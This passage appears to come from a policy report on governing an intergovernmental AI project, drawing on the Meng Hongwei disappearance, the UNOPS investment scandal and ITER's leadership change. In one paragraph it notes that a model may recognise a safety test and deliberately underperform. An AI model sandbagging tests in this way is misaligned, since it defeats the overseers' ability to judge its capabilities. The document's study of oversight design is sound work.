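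### The duty of loyalty and the limits of immunity

Article 100 of the UN Charter contains the usual ban on taking instructions from governments, along with a promise by member states not to try to influence the Secretary-General or the staff. The constitution of Interpol, which helps police forces in different countries share information, has an almost identical clause. Neither text sets a penalty for a government that breaks its promise. A government that gives a director orders usually risks only embarrassment, even though the director can lose the job for following them.

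A 1946 convention gives the Secretary-General and the most senior UN officials the broader immunity of diplomats, which covers their private lives, in addition to the usual protection for official acts. The Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the UN. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's own immunity. An AI project's council should likewise decide whether to waive the director's immunity, since directors should not decide whether a court may try them.

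Diplomatic immunity normally doesn't protect a director at home, because diplomats have no immunity from their own country's courts. Immunity for official acts does apply there, in principle. In 1989 the International Court of Justice considered the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert working for the UN whom Romania would not let travel. The court advised that such experts keep their immunity against their own state unless that state entered a reservation to the convention. But a home government can bring charges over something unrelated to the international post, such as an earlier job. It also controls the director's passport and can often put pressure on their relatives.

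Some governments and armed groups ignore immunity. In March 2026, 118 UN staff were in detention, according to JURIST's *UN chief says continued detention of 118 UN staffers across globe violates* (2026).

The director's protection also depends on which agreements a country has joined. Interpol's immunities differ from country to country, and in November 2025 its General Assembly adopted a general agreement for members to sign. Bromund and Grossman object in *Why Interpol's Member Nations Should Reject Its New Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that the agreement would make it harder for people whom governments wrongly pursue through Interpol's systems to sue Interpol. An AI project could avoid that objection by writing the director's personal protection into its charter and settling separately when outsiders may sue the project.

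### The disappearance of Interpol's president

Interpol's secretary general runs its staff and budget, and is therefore its director. In 2018 that was Jürgen Stock of Germany. The president chairs the General Assembly and the 13-member Executive Committee, which supervises the secretary general. Meng Hongwei, president since 2016, was therefore closer to a council's chair than to a director. He was also still a vice-minister of public security in China.

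Meng disappeared after travelling to China in late September 2018. Stock later said that Interpol learned of the disappearance from media reports on 5 October, after Meng's wife, Grace Meng, had reported him missing (South China Morning Post, *Interpol can’t investigate Chinese president’s disappearance*). Interpol first responded that this was a matter for the French and Chinese authorities (*Media statement concerning Mr Meng Hongwei*, 2018). The next day Stock asked China, through police channels, to clarify Meng's status. His statement mentioned "concerns over the President's well-being" (Interpol, 2018).

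On 7 October a high-level Chinese delegation came to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon and said that Meng had written a letter of resignation and no longer represented China at Interpol. China's Interpol office sent the letter later that day. That night, *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (Interpol, 2018) announced that Interpol had received the resignation "with immediate effect". Kim Jong Yang of South Korea, the senior vice-president, became acting president. China announced the same day that it was investigating Meng.

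By 8 October, before any court had heard the case, the head of Meng's ministry was describing the damage that Meng's "bribe-taking" had done to the Communist Party, KCUR (2018) reported. Meng confessed at a hearing in June 2019, and in January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to 13 years and six months in prison, according to DW's *Ex-Interpol chief sentenced to 13 years in jail* (2020). The court found that he had used his posts in the ministry and the coast guard to take bribes worth more than 14.46 million yuan ($2.1 million) between 2005 and 2017, according to *China's former Interpol chief sentenced to 13 years for corruption* (2020) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He did not appeal, but his wife says the charges were political.

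The verdict does not show that Meng resigned freely, since he could have been guilty and still have signed the resignation letter under threat. Journalists asked Stock whether Interpol had any assurance that Meng had written the letter himself and without duress. Stock answered only that he had no reason to suspect "that anything was forced or wrong".

### Why Interpol accepted the resignation

Stock gave his reasons on 8 November 2018. He said Interpol was "not an investigative body" and its role was not to govern its members. Interpol was strongly encouraging China to provide more information, he said, but if a country reported that its delegate was under investigation and had resigned, "then we have to accept" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). He also said the bribery charges were unrelated to Meng's work at Interpol (SBS).

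Interpol's constitution requires members of its Executive Committee to act for Interpol and not for their countries. But the General Assembly elects the president from among the national delegates, and under Article 23 anyone who stops being a delegate must leave the committee. China could therefore have ended Meng Hongwei's presidency by withdrawing him as a delegate, even without a resignation letter, and Interpol could not have kept him in office.

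But Interpol did not have to treat the letter as genuine. Under Interpol's *General Regulations* (2024), the senior vice-president takes over temporarily if the president cannot serve "for any reason whatsoever". If the wording was similar in 2018, Kim could have taken over simply because Meng was missing. Interpol could then have announced that China had withdrawn its delegate and that nobody had been able to check the letter with Meng.

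Interpol may have relied on the letter partly because its General Assembly in Dubai was approaching. The constitution provides for electing a replacement after a president resigns or dies, but does not mention a president who loses delegate status. The resignation allowed Interpol to hold an election six weeks later without a legal argument.

Stock said the rules forbade him to look into what had happened to Meng. But as Human Rights Watch's *Interpol’s Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief* (2018) pointed out, no rule forbade him to express concern about a vanished colleague. Interpol had expressed concern on 6 October, but stopped once the letter arrived. An earlier Human Rights Watch article (2018) argued that Interpol should have foreseen the danger, because any Chinese official was vulnerable to Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. Taken far enough, that argument would exclude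 Chinese officials from every international post. It would be fairer to bar anyone, whatever their country, from holding a national office and an international post at the same time.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why China Shouldn’t Run Interpol* accepts that China was not inherently wrong to charge one of its nationals who happened to lead Interpol. An international post should not shelter someone from a genuine bribery case. But Interpol could have accepted China's right to prosecute Meng and still asked to speak to him before announcing his resignation.

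In April 2019, representatives of Meng and his wife, Grace Meng, filed a claim against Interpol at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to Euronews (2019). She accused the organisation of failing to protect her family and of being complicit in China's actions. Interpol called the allegations "baseless", NDTV reported. The court keeps such proceedings and rulings confidential, according to Macau Daily Times, and no outcome seems to have become public.

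The UN had handled a similar case very differently. On 27 December 1985, Romania invited Liviu Bota, the Romanian director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) in Geneva, to come home for a day or two of consultations. Once he arrived, it refused to let him leave, as Bota recalled in UNIDIR's *Reflections* (2020). Romania told the UN that Bota had resigned. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar did not accept this and insisted that Bota submit any resignation personally, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN diplomat missing for six months*.

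Even so, Romania held Bota until February 1988, according to a biography published by FUMN, and by then he was no longer the institute's director. But the UN never helped Romania present the detention as a voluntary departure. A General Assembly committee spent a whole meeting on the case in 1987, and a Romanian representative later acknowledged that the detention was political. The institute never had more than ten staff and could manage without its director. An AI project could not wait two years, so its charter would need one rule for when a resignation is valid and another for who runs the project in the meantime.

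### Pressure without an arrest

A government can also impose financial sanctions on a director, as the United States did to Karim Khan, the ICC prosecutor, in 2025. US sanctions largely bar American banks and companies from dealing with the sanctioned person. If an American company built the AI project's models under contract, it might be unable to lawfully take instructions from a sanctioned director. The founding states could promise in the charter not to sanction the project's officials, and pass national laws to exempt them. But legislatures would dislike giving up this power in advance, and could repeal the exemption later.

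A government can put pressure on the director by threatening the whole organisation's funding, as the United States did in 2002 when José Bustani headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Interpol suspends the vote of a member that has not paid for the current and previous financial years. That would be far too slow for an AI project, which could miss a generation of models in that time. Members could instead pay a year's costs in advance into an account that the project controls. This would tie up billions, and a government could still refuse to make the next payment.

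Visas are a smaller problem when the host country cooperates. In 2019 the United States revoked the visa of Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, but she could keep working because the court is in the Netherlands. A project based in the United States would be more exposed. Its agreement with the host should guarantee entry and residence to the director and their family for the whole term. The host would give up some control over its borders, and would probably insist on an exception for national security.

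Governments can also influence the director's subordinates. The project would probably borrow security specialists from national agencies, and they might favor their government without being told to, knowing that their next promotion depended on superiors at home. The charter could require the project to pay and evaluate borrowed staff itself, and to keep them out of the posts that control the model weights. But those posts could then be hard to fill, because few people outside the agencies have defended a computer network against a foreign state, and an agency that gets nothing in return may lend its weaker staff.

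Offers of later posts are harder to detect, because a government can hint at a reward without promising anything. The 1946 resolution that gave the Secretary-General a five-year term also discourages members from offering a retiring Secretary-General, at least immediately, any government post where confidential information could embarrass other members, but it sets no penalty.

An AI project could bar its former director from working for any member government for two years, in addition to the ban on returning to the contractor. It would pay the director a salary during that time. Stopping the salary would be almost the only penalty the project could impose once the director had left. The rule would deter some candidates, especially civil servants on leave from a national career.

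### Rules for a detained or missing director

The charter should make a resignation valid only if the director gives it in person to the council, or to a neutral witness the council has named in advance. The meeting should take place outside the territory of any government that is holding the director, because a prisoner cannot count on speaking privately. This would prevent a government from creating a vacancy by producing a resignation letter. Part of the burden would fall on the director, who may want to resign in order to be released. A director who is ill in hospital would also have to wait for the witness to arrive before resigning.

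If the director is under arrest or out of contact, the powers of the office should pass automatically to an acting director. Under Interpol's regulations, the highest-ranking official stands in for a secretary general who cannot work, unless the Executive Committee objects. An AI project would need a more exact trigger, such as 24 hours without contact. This would cause some false alarms, and an ambitious deputy could wrongly declare the director missing, so the powers should return as soon as the director appears, in person and free, before the council's chair.

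If an arrested director's powers pass automatically to a stand-in, a hostile government gets part of what it wants, because the arrest puts somebody else in charge. To reduce this benefit, the council should choose the stand-in in advance from a different country, and the detained director should keep the title and salary. The acting director could halt training runs but not start larger ones, the same limits that apply during a deadlocked election. If the detention lasted many months, the council would still have to choose a successor.

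Residence and travel rules make an arrest less likely. They could require the director to live near headquarters, give up any national office, and travel only to countries, including their own, that have guaranteed safe passage in writing. But visiting governments is part of the job, and some would take offence at being asked for a guarantee. A director might also need the council's permission to visit a dying parent. Moving the director's household to the host country protects only the relatives who move. French police protected Grace Meng and her two children in Lyon, but France could not have protected relatives in China. The rules would also give an American director almost no protection from the American government if the project were based in the United States.

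### Security clearances, passwords and orders under duress

The nine democracies in the example are more likely to pressure a director by withdrawing a security clearance than by making a secret arrest. If the charter required the director to hold a clearance from their own country, that country could end the appointment by withdrawing it, much as China could end Meng's presidency by withdrawing him as a delegate. The panel that reviews objections to candidates should therefore review withdrawals too. During the review, the director could stay in office without access to the weights. This would be awkward if the accusation proved false, but much safer than leaving access in place if it were true.

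Anyone who detained an AI project's director could try to force them to reveal passwords, details of how the project protects its weights, or research methods that a rival could use. The best protection is to give the director little access. Copying or releasing the weights should require the approval of several people in different places, and the director should travel without any device that can connect to the project's systems. Staff should revoke the director's access as soon as the director's powers pass to someone else.

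If a government detains the director, the project can revoke the director's access but cannot erase what the director remembers. The director has to know what the models can do and how reliable the safeguards are, but does not need the keys or the guards' exact procedures. Withholding more than the keys and procedures would make the director less useful to a captor, but also worse at running the project.

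A captor could also force the director to give orders by telephone. An impostor could fake an order even on a video call, since AI can imitate a person's face and voice. Staff should refuse any remote order to release a model, move the weights or relax security until a second senior official has confirmed it with the director in person. This would delay some genuine orders when the director is travelling. An order to stop a training run could be exempt, because obeying a false one would usually only delay the run.

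## Supervising the director's work

A council that meets a few times a year learns about its organisation mostly from the director. The director's staff write the progress reports, and delegates with a long agenda have little time to look for omissions. Former members of OpenAI's board said that the chief executive they dismissed in 2023 had kept important information from them.

This problem was serious at the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which builds infrastructure and buys goods for UN agencies and governments. Between 2018 and early 2020, its director approved $58.8 million of investments in housing and renewable energy, all in companies linked to one British businessman. In a 2020 report to its board, UNOPS described its investments as having "strict oversight requirements in place within established investing frameworks". That July, the UN's external auditors wrote that UNOPS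 had authorised the same investments "without any formal governance structure or framework". At the board's request, the accounting firm KPMG reviewed these events in *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022), which examined procedures and did not judge whether any individual had committed misconduct.

UNOPS adopted a formal accountability framework in 2008, ten years before the first investment. By 2023, 19 UN organisations had such a framework, according to *Review of accountability frameworks in the United Nations system organizations* (Lozinskiy, 2023), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. None of the frameworks included a way to tell whether it was working.

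### Appraisals and the choice of deputies

In a yearly appraisal, the council agrees objectives with the director and later compares them with the results. This can reveal a late data centre or an overspent budget, but international organisations rarely appraise their heads this way. Lottholz and von Billerbeck (2019), in *Senior Leadership Performance Management in International Organizations*, cite a World Economic Forum review of 11 organisations, very few of which appraised their leaders every year. Their own study, based on 58 interviews, covers officials just below the head. It found that governments had little desire to rigorously assess people they had appointed through political bargaining, and that diplomats tended to avoid criticism. Some staff also feared that a bad appraisal of a leader would harm the whole organisation.

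A director can weaken an appraisal by proposing vague objectives, or none. UNOPS's board approved the investment programme without receiving any targets for it, so the board had no agreed way to judge whether the programme was failing. Badly chosen objectives could also do harm in an AI project. A deadline for matching a rival's model would reward the director for skipping tests, and a target of few incidents would reward the director for hiding incidents. It would be better to measure how often outside testers find a serious problem that the project's own tests missed.

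The council can also reserve the right to approve the director's deputies. This gives the organisation senior officials who do not owe their jobs entirely to the director, although it does not detect problems by itself. The member states of the International Criminal Court elect its deputy prosecutors, but only from candidates whom the prosecutor nominates. A director who controls nominations in this way can offer the council several candidates who are all loyal to the director.

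Approving the appointment of deputies also achieves little if the director can change who reports to whom. At UNOPS, most management functions came under a single deputy. According to KPMG, he developed the investments, presented them to a review panel, sat on the panel and signed the contracts once the director had approved them. Every other panel member except the director worked under him. Panel members raised several of the risks but still endorsed the investments. An AI project's council should therefore approve the reporting lines of the heads of security and testing as well as their appointments, and the director should need the council's consent to dismiss either of them.

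### Auditors and inspectors

External auditors check an organisation's accounts every year and report to its member states. They are hard for a director to influence, and at UNOPS they found the problem, but UNOPS had already committed all $58.8 million by the time they published their observations. They also gave the accounts a clean opinion and put the criticism in the longer accompanying report, where a busy delegate could easily miss it. A yearly audit of an AI project would similarly reveal an unauthorised training run only months after it had ended.

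An internal inspector works in the organisation all year and can examine far more than its accounts. UNOPS had an internal inspection office, but it had no power to investigate the director or the deputy. When an anonymous whistleblower complained about the investments in early 2019, the UN's central investigators passed the complaint to this office. Neither body investigated it at the time, because it concerned the deputy. That March, UNOPS approved its largest set of loans, worth $30 million. The inspectors later opened their own inquiries, but in January 2021 they were told to communicate about them through the general counsel, a member of the senior management team. They completed the inquiries in the second half of 2021.

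The Joint Inspection Unit had already proposed remedies for most of these weaknesses. Roscher (2020), in *Review of the state of the investigation function*, recommended that inspectors be able to open a case without the director's approval, and that their appointment and dismissal require the council's approval. Roscher also recommended that they serve five to seven years, preferably without renewal, and not take another job in the organisation afterwards. An audit committee should review the inspector's budget, Roscher added, since a director who cannot dismiss an inspector may still be able to leave the office short of staff. UNOPS's audit committee could hardly have provided this check, because the director chose its members and it existed to advise the director.

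Inspectors also need direct access to the council. In 2022 the UNOPS board asked its chief inspector how free the office was to choose what to investigate and when to brief the board. A new charter that August granted the office "free and unrestricted access" to the board. The old charter had done the same, but KPMG found that this had not worked in practice. One likely difficulty is that an inspector who has to request a meeting is in effect accusing the director of something. If the council meets the inspector every quarter without the director present, a meeting doesn't imply an accusation.

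In the nine-member example, appointing or dismissing the inspector should take six votes, so that four governments loyal to the director could not remove the inspector.

### Staff reports and outside assessments

Staff often know about a problem long before it appears in the accounts. The 2019 UNOPS complaint, which mentioned the lack of competitive bidding, reached investigators before the largest loans were made. But KPMG's interviews suggested that staff did not trust the system to keep complaints confidential, feared retaliation and were unsure which office handled what. According to Devex's *Review slams culture of fear, potential fraud, other failings at UNOPS*, the news site had reported irregularities in the programme in April 2022, months before the outside reviews. An AI project has an extra reason to make internal complaints work, because an employee who gives up on them and goes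 to the press might reveal technical secrets along with the wrongdoing.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States government could reduce the risks if it brought AGI development under its own control. It proposes that an employee with a safety concern could remain anonymous by sending a representative to argue the case. A panel would then have to try to resolve the disagreement as well as record it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three-person panels, ideally drawn from outside the employee's chain of command, for technical disputes of this kind.

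Legal protection for whistleblowers is harder to arrange. US law protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be impossible to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a looser test, under which employees would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. An intergovernmental project's immunity might keep its employees from using national whistleblower laws, so its charter would have to protect them and let an administrative tribunal enforce that protection. The director could still punish someone quietly by not renewing their contract, so the project should have to justify any non-renewal to the tribunal if the employee has recently made a complaint.

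In a management assessment, outsiders periodically review how the organisation is run and report to the council. It suits problems that no single complaint or transaction reveals, such as a climate of fear or a director who cannot delegate. ITER's members commission one every two years, and the 2013 assessment recommended a faster change of director. The Joint Inspection Unit reviews UN bodies and reports to their member states, but much less often. Its 2026 review of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, followed up one from 2011, according to the unit's *JIU Issues Review of Management and Administration in UNESCO*. Councils can also request a review without waiting for the next one. UN Today reported that the World Meteorological Organization's governing body asked the unit to review its governance.

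Assessors can only recommend, so a director can accept their advice and do little about it. UN organisations told the Joint Inspection Unit that they had carried out 99% of the recommendations they had accepted from its 2011 report on accountability. But when Lozinskiy checked a small sample, some of the changes were not what the unit had intended. The council should have the inspector confirm that a recommendation has been carried out before closing it. Assessors should also examine the council's work. According to UNOPS, a second outside review of the organisation made 43 recommendations to its management and five to its board.

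### What the council of an AI project would need to know

The council would need regular information about which training runs have started, how the project is using its computing power, how models did in safety tests before staff began using them, what has gone wrong, and who has access to the model weights. It would need a source other than the director for each of these.

Training runs and the use of computing power are the easiest parts of the director's work to check. The software that assigns work to the chips keeps a log, and the inspector could automatically receive a copy and compare it with the data centre's electricity use. The rules should define a large run by the amount of computation, because the director could otherwise call one an experiment or split it into several smaller runs. The log should separate training, running existing models and renting capacity to customers.

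Safety tests have to come before internal use as well as before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model can do damage while only the project's staff are using it, for example if someone steals its weights or staff lose control of it. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. The expert reviewers therefore need the full test records, because a director's summary could report every score accurately and still leave out signs that the model did this.

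The same paper proposes three triggers for a report: a fixed date such as the end of each quarter, a set increase in computing power, and the appearance of any capability on a predefined list. The second trigger uses "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

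Hastings-Woodhouse would make technical staff report a capability well before it reached the level at which work must stop. This would give the council time to prepare and make it harder for a director to present a pause as a complete surprise. Incidents need a similar rule, because whoever decides how serious an incident is also decides whether the council finds out. Staff should classify incidents using written criteria, and the inspector should be able to raise a rating but not lower it.

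The inspector should hold a current list of every person and automated system that can read or copy the weights. Most delegates would need only the totals and any unusual changes, since a spy could use a full list of names to choose whom to approach.

### Whether expert boards could deliver bad news

Diplomats cannot judge most of this material themselves, so the blueprint for a European laboratory by Petropoulos and colleagues provides two boards of outside experts that report directly to the council. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic matters and check that the laboratory was keeping to its purpose. The council would appoint its first members, who would later propose their successors for the council's approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board, also appointed by the council, would audit the laboratory's safety framework and advise on enlarging and releasing models.

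The Mission Alignment Board could probably report bad news over the director's objection. The director does not choose its members, and the blueprint calls for parts of its audits to be public and protected from management influence. But the governance chapter gives the board no explicit right to demand records, so a director could limit what it learns by withholding them, even while leaving it free to publish.

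The Scaling and Deployment Board would help the laboratory's leaders write the safety framework, share responsibility with the Director of Security for making sure staff followed it, and then audit the result. If the framework failed, the board would have to criticise its own work. It should keep the audit and give up its share of the responsibility for daily compliance.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives her board more power. It would consist of technical experts, with the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. Its approval, by a supermajority, would be necessary at four points:

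- before the first and largest stage of training
- between that stage and further training
- before the project uses the model internally
- before the model receives access to more systems, data or computing power

Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to this board, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team at the same time. A director who wanted to suppress a report would have to silence all three. The risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but would not manage the risks itself, so it would have less reason to play them down.

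This design would work better than the blueprint's against a director who withholds information, but it assumes a single government. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as they do for US nuclear safety commissioners. He also suggests creating a special inspector general for the project, but a US president can remove an inspector general. In an intergovernmental project, the council would have to make these appointments, or one country would control the supervisors.

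The paper also notes that nobody has reliable methods for estimating catastrophic risk, and that developers may be unable to show that very advanced models are safe before training them. It concludes that pauses are likely. Governments that had paid for rapid progress might then want to overrule the experts. In the nine-member example, the council could do so by six votes, after hearing from the experts without the director in the room, so governments could not later claim that they had not been warned.

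### The cost of close supervision

Every report takes time away from research and gives each government that receives it another chance to interfere. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that many public bodies audit small expenses closely but leave their biggest decisions unexamined. They blame added bureaucracy for the later decline of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and cite political interference at the European Innovation Council. They propose that the council set strategy and stay out of daily work.

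That division would protect researchers from nine sets of political instructions, but the UNOPS case shows its weakness. The UNOPS board considered the strategy and encouraged the move into investment. The problems came from matters that looked operational, such as the choice of partner and the lack of proper checks on it. In an AI project, letting an unreleased model run experiments unsupervised could be the riskiest decision of the year, even though it might look like a routine decision about staff tools.

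Specialists should examine the details and bring only the exceptions to the council. Automatic logs take up almost none of researchers' time, and an inspector who reads them has no national industry to favour. Delegates should be able to question the inspector but not instruct research teams. The experts should rule only on technical safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and leave governments to decide how a model is used. She concedes that the two are hard to separate completely, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk an expert accepts.

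### A reporting calendar for nine states

In this sample calendar, a report bypasses the director if its author sends it straight to the council. The director gets a copy at the same time and can reply, but cannot edit or delay the report.

| When | Report | Author | Bypasses the director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | Serious incident, or a capability on the agreed list | Technical staff on duty | Yes |
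| At each doubling of effective compute | Safety test results | Testing team | Yes |
| Before a large training run or internal use of a new model | Safety case from the developers, with a separate risk estimate and the experts' decision | Developers, risk team and expert board | Yes |
| Monthly | Training runs, computing power by use, and changes in access to the weights | Inspector, from automatic logs | Yes |
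| Quarterly | Progress, spending and plans | Director | No |
| Quarterly, in closed session | Unresolved concerns and staff complaints | Inspector and expert board | Yes |
| Yearly | Audit of the accounts | External auditors | Yes |
| Yearly | Appraisal against agreed objectives | Council, using the director's self-assessment and the inspector's evidence | Partly |
| Every two years | Management assessment | Outside assessors | Yes |

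The first management assessment should arrive about three months before the council's two-year review of the director's appointment, so governments have time to question the assessors before voting. Urgent reports should go to the permanent representatives of all nine states at once. If they went only to the council's chair, a chair whose government supported the director could hold them back until the next meeting.

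## Replacing a director who manages badly

A council that receives a critical management assessment still has to act on it. Probably the best-documented change of leadership in any joint technical project is ITER's. In October 2013, outside assessors told its council that the project's leadership was weak and advised it to choose a new director sooner than planned. The new director took office more than 16 months later.

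### Seven members and seven agencies

ITER is building an experimental reactor to show that nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to start. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, but they contribute mostly components, not money. Each member has its own agency, which orders that member's share of the parts from companies. The members chose this arrangement because they all wanted their industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor. As a result, six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets (Science, 2014).

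The director had to deliver a working machine but could not give orders to the agencies that supplied its parts. Bernard Bigot, the French official who became director in 2015, described the consequences in *Nuclear physics*, an article in *Nature*. Europe was making seven of the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea the other two, using different techniques and tolerances, and the central organisation then had to fit them together. Any change to one part affected others, and the resulting arguments had already cost tens of millions of euros. Agencies that disagreed with the director sometimes went to their governments' delegates on the council, who pressured the director on their behalf.

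The director did not fully control the deputies either. Each came from a different member, ran a large department and acted as that member's official representative. The representative role was hard to reconcile with ITER's charter, which forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

The charter, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), also gives every member a veto over appointing or replacing the director and over changes to the main management structure. The council could hold a weighted vote on many other matters, but in practice it acted only when all seven members agreed.

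Japan was allowed to name the first director, Kaname Ikeda, as compensation for losing the competition to host the reactor. When Ikeda left in 2010, the members let Japan fill the post again, and the physicist Osamu Motojima took over as part of a management shake-up. In 2006 the members had expected the reactor to start operating in 2016 and to cost €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. By early 2014 the official date was 2020, which few people believed, and the estimated cost was at least €16 billion.

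### The assessment of 2013

Every two years, ITER's council appoints an assessor to review the project's management. The council sets the scope of the review, and the assessor has full access to staff and records. According to American officials interviewed for the US Government Accountability Office's *Fusion Energy* (2014), the United States pressed for these assessments when the members negotiated the charter. The council can choose the assessor without unanimity, so a single member cannot prevent a critical review, though that member can prevent the council from replacing the director afterwards.

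William Madia, a former head of two American national laboratories, led the third assessment. His colleagues were Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy energy secretary, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). The whole council accepted the findings, even though the team was entirely American and could be accused of speaking for one impatient member.

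ITER never officially published the full report, as Michel Claessens, its former head of communications, notes in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (2020), so outsiders cannot check how many people the team interviewed or how it weighed what they said. They know the report mainly through its executive summary, which *The New Yorker* put online, and through people who had read the rest.

Madia's team called the leadership "weak" and warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). GAO reports that staff had worked out schedules they thought were more realistic, but senior managers insisted on keeping the official one from 2010 and did not let staff challenge it openly. The council was therefore supervising the project against dates that many staff did not believe.

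The team also found that ITER's culture resembled a research institute's, with long debates and key decisions that nobody felt responsible for. ITER had too many senior managers, partly because the mix of nationalities had to reflect each member's share of the funding. The team identified one level of management that ITER could abolish.

Madia's team also criticized the council, which had not acted on many recommendations from the 2009 assessment. The team blamed this on the council's reliance on consensus, which led it to postpone difficult decisions. The team made 11 recommendations and warned that adopting only a few would achieve little. A source told Science that the assessors wanted the council to "accelerate the transition to a new director general".

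### How Motojima left

ITER (2013) announced that the council had received the assessment at its meeting of 20–21 November 2013 and agreed with the findings. According to ITER (2014), the council held an extraordinary meeting on 13 February 2014 and unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. The council also restricted the assessment to a few council members and senior managers. Robert Iotti, the American engineer who had become its chair in January, said the council feared that outsiders would read the assessment as proof of a major failure.

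Motojima stayed in office and had to carry out reforms prompted by criticism of his own management. He said he agreed with all the recommendations. But the council was not convinced that his reorganisation was the right answer and endorsed it only temporarily. By June, Iotti was saying publicly that the council would select a successor by the end of the year. National agencies that had already resisted Motojima now had even less reason to give way to him.

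The United States Senate added to the pressure. In April, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for ITER's funding, threatened to eliminate the $150 million the government had requested for the project. That summer the subcommittee voted for the United States to withdraw, though Congress dropped the measure from the final budget. Iotti complained that Senate staff did not seem to accept that reforms took time.

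In November 2014 the council nominated Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission and had represented France in its dealings with ITER since 2008. It appointed him on 5 March 2015, and he started the same day (ITER, 2015). Motojima's term would have ended in June, so the accelerated transition brought the change forward by only three or four months.

The public record describes Motojima's departure as agreed. Fusion for Energy's *Bernard Bigot appointed as new ITER Director General* (2015), a notice from the EU's agency for ITER, attributed the "early handover" to the project's move from design to construction and recorded the council's gratitude. Motojima said he was pleased with the choice of Bigot. He and Bigot had spent months preparing the transition, and one of Bigot's first acts was to name Motojima Director-General Emeritus.

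Any terms they agreed are not public, but the other members had a strong reason to avoid a confrontation, because under the voting rule Japan alone could have vetoed Motojima's replacement. An honorary title was easy to grant, and it let Japan and Motojima accept the change without endorsing the criticism. The drawback was that the official explanation left out the main reason for the change. If Motojima had applied to run another organisation, its search committee would not have learned about the assessment from ITER's announcement.

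### What Bigot asked for

Bigot had not sought the job. The members asked him to apply, so he could set conditions, and he accepted on the condition that the director receive full authority over the whole project. He submitted an action plan in January 2015, and the council endorsed it at the meeting that appointed him. Bigot's article and Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) describe the changes.

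| Matter | Before March 2015 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical decisions | Disputes with agencies could last for months | The director decides, and the council quickly settles any dispute with an agency's head |
| National agencies | Worked largely independently of the central organisation | Their heads meet the director at least once a month on an Executive Project Board |
| Money for design changes | A very small fund, with council approval for anything more | A larger reserve fund that the director controls |
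| Senior posts | Deputies also represented their countries | The director chooses on merit, and the council approves only two deputies |

Agencies often refused to change a component until they knew who would pay. With the reserve fund, the director could order the change and compensate the agency. Bigot thought such a fund should equal about 20% of fabrication costs, but told Physics Today that his would be "several percent" of the cost of the components. He estimated that waiting for a decision cost more than $1 million a day, according to E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*.

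The council made these changes without amending the charter, which would have required all seven members to ratify the new text. That saved years, but it left the agencies legally separate, and a later council could take the new powers back.

Bigot's conditions happened to match what the assessors wanted. Another candidate might have demanded fewer reports or a weaker inspector, and a council desperate to fill the post might have agreed. An AI project's founders would do better to settle the director's powers in the charter, before any candidate can bargain over them.

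### Schedule and cost after the change

The reorganisation went quickly. By the end of 2015 the new senior managers were in place, and joint teams from the central organisation and the agencies were working on the vacuum vessel and the buildings. Bigot (2015) told a fusion conference that the council had also approved 29 milestones for 2016 and 2017. Delegates could check each of these within two years, whereas under the old schedule they had mostly been waiting for a distant completion date.

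The long-term forecasts were less successful. In 2016 ITER adopted a new schedule, and its managers asked for another €4.6 billion. An anonymous expert called the plan "all fiction" in a news report reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *ITER fusion*. In 2024 Pietro Barabaschi, who became director after Bigot died in office, presented a new schedule, which ITER (2024) compares with the 2016 one.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
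|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| First use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large-scale fusion | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay to first operation makes the slippage look worse than it was, since the later milestones slipped by three and four years. The 2025 run would have been a brief test with little scientific value, whereas in 2034 the machine will be more complete and will start proper research at once. Barabaschi said the delay would add €5 billion to the cost, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Some of the trouble came from outside the management structure. In early 2022, for example, the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding.

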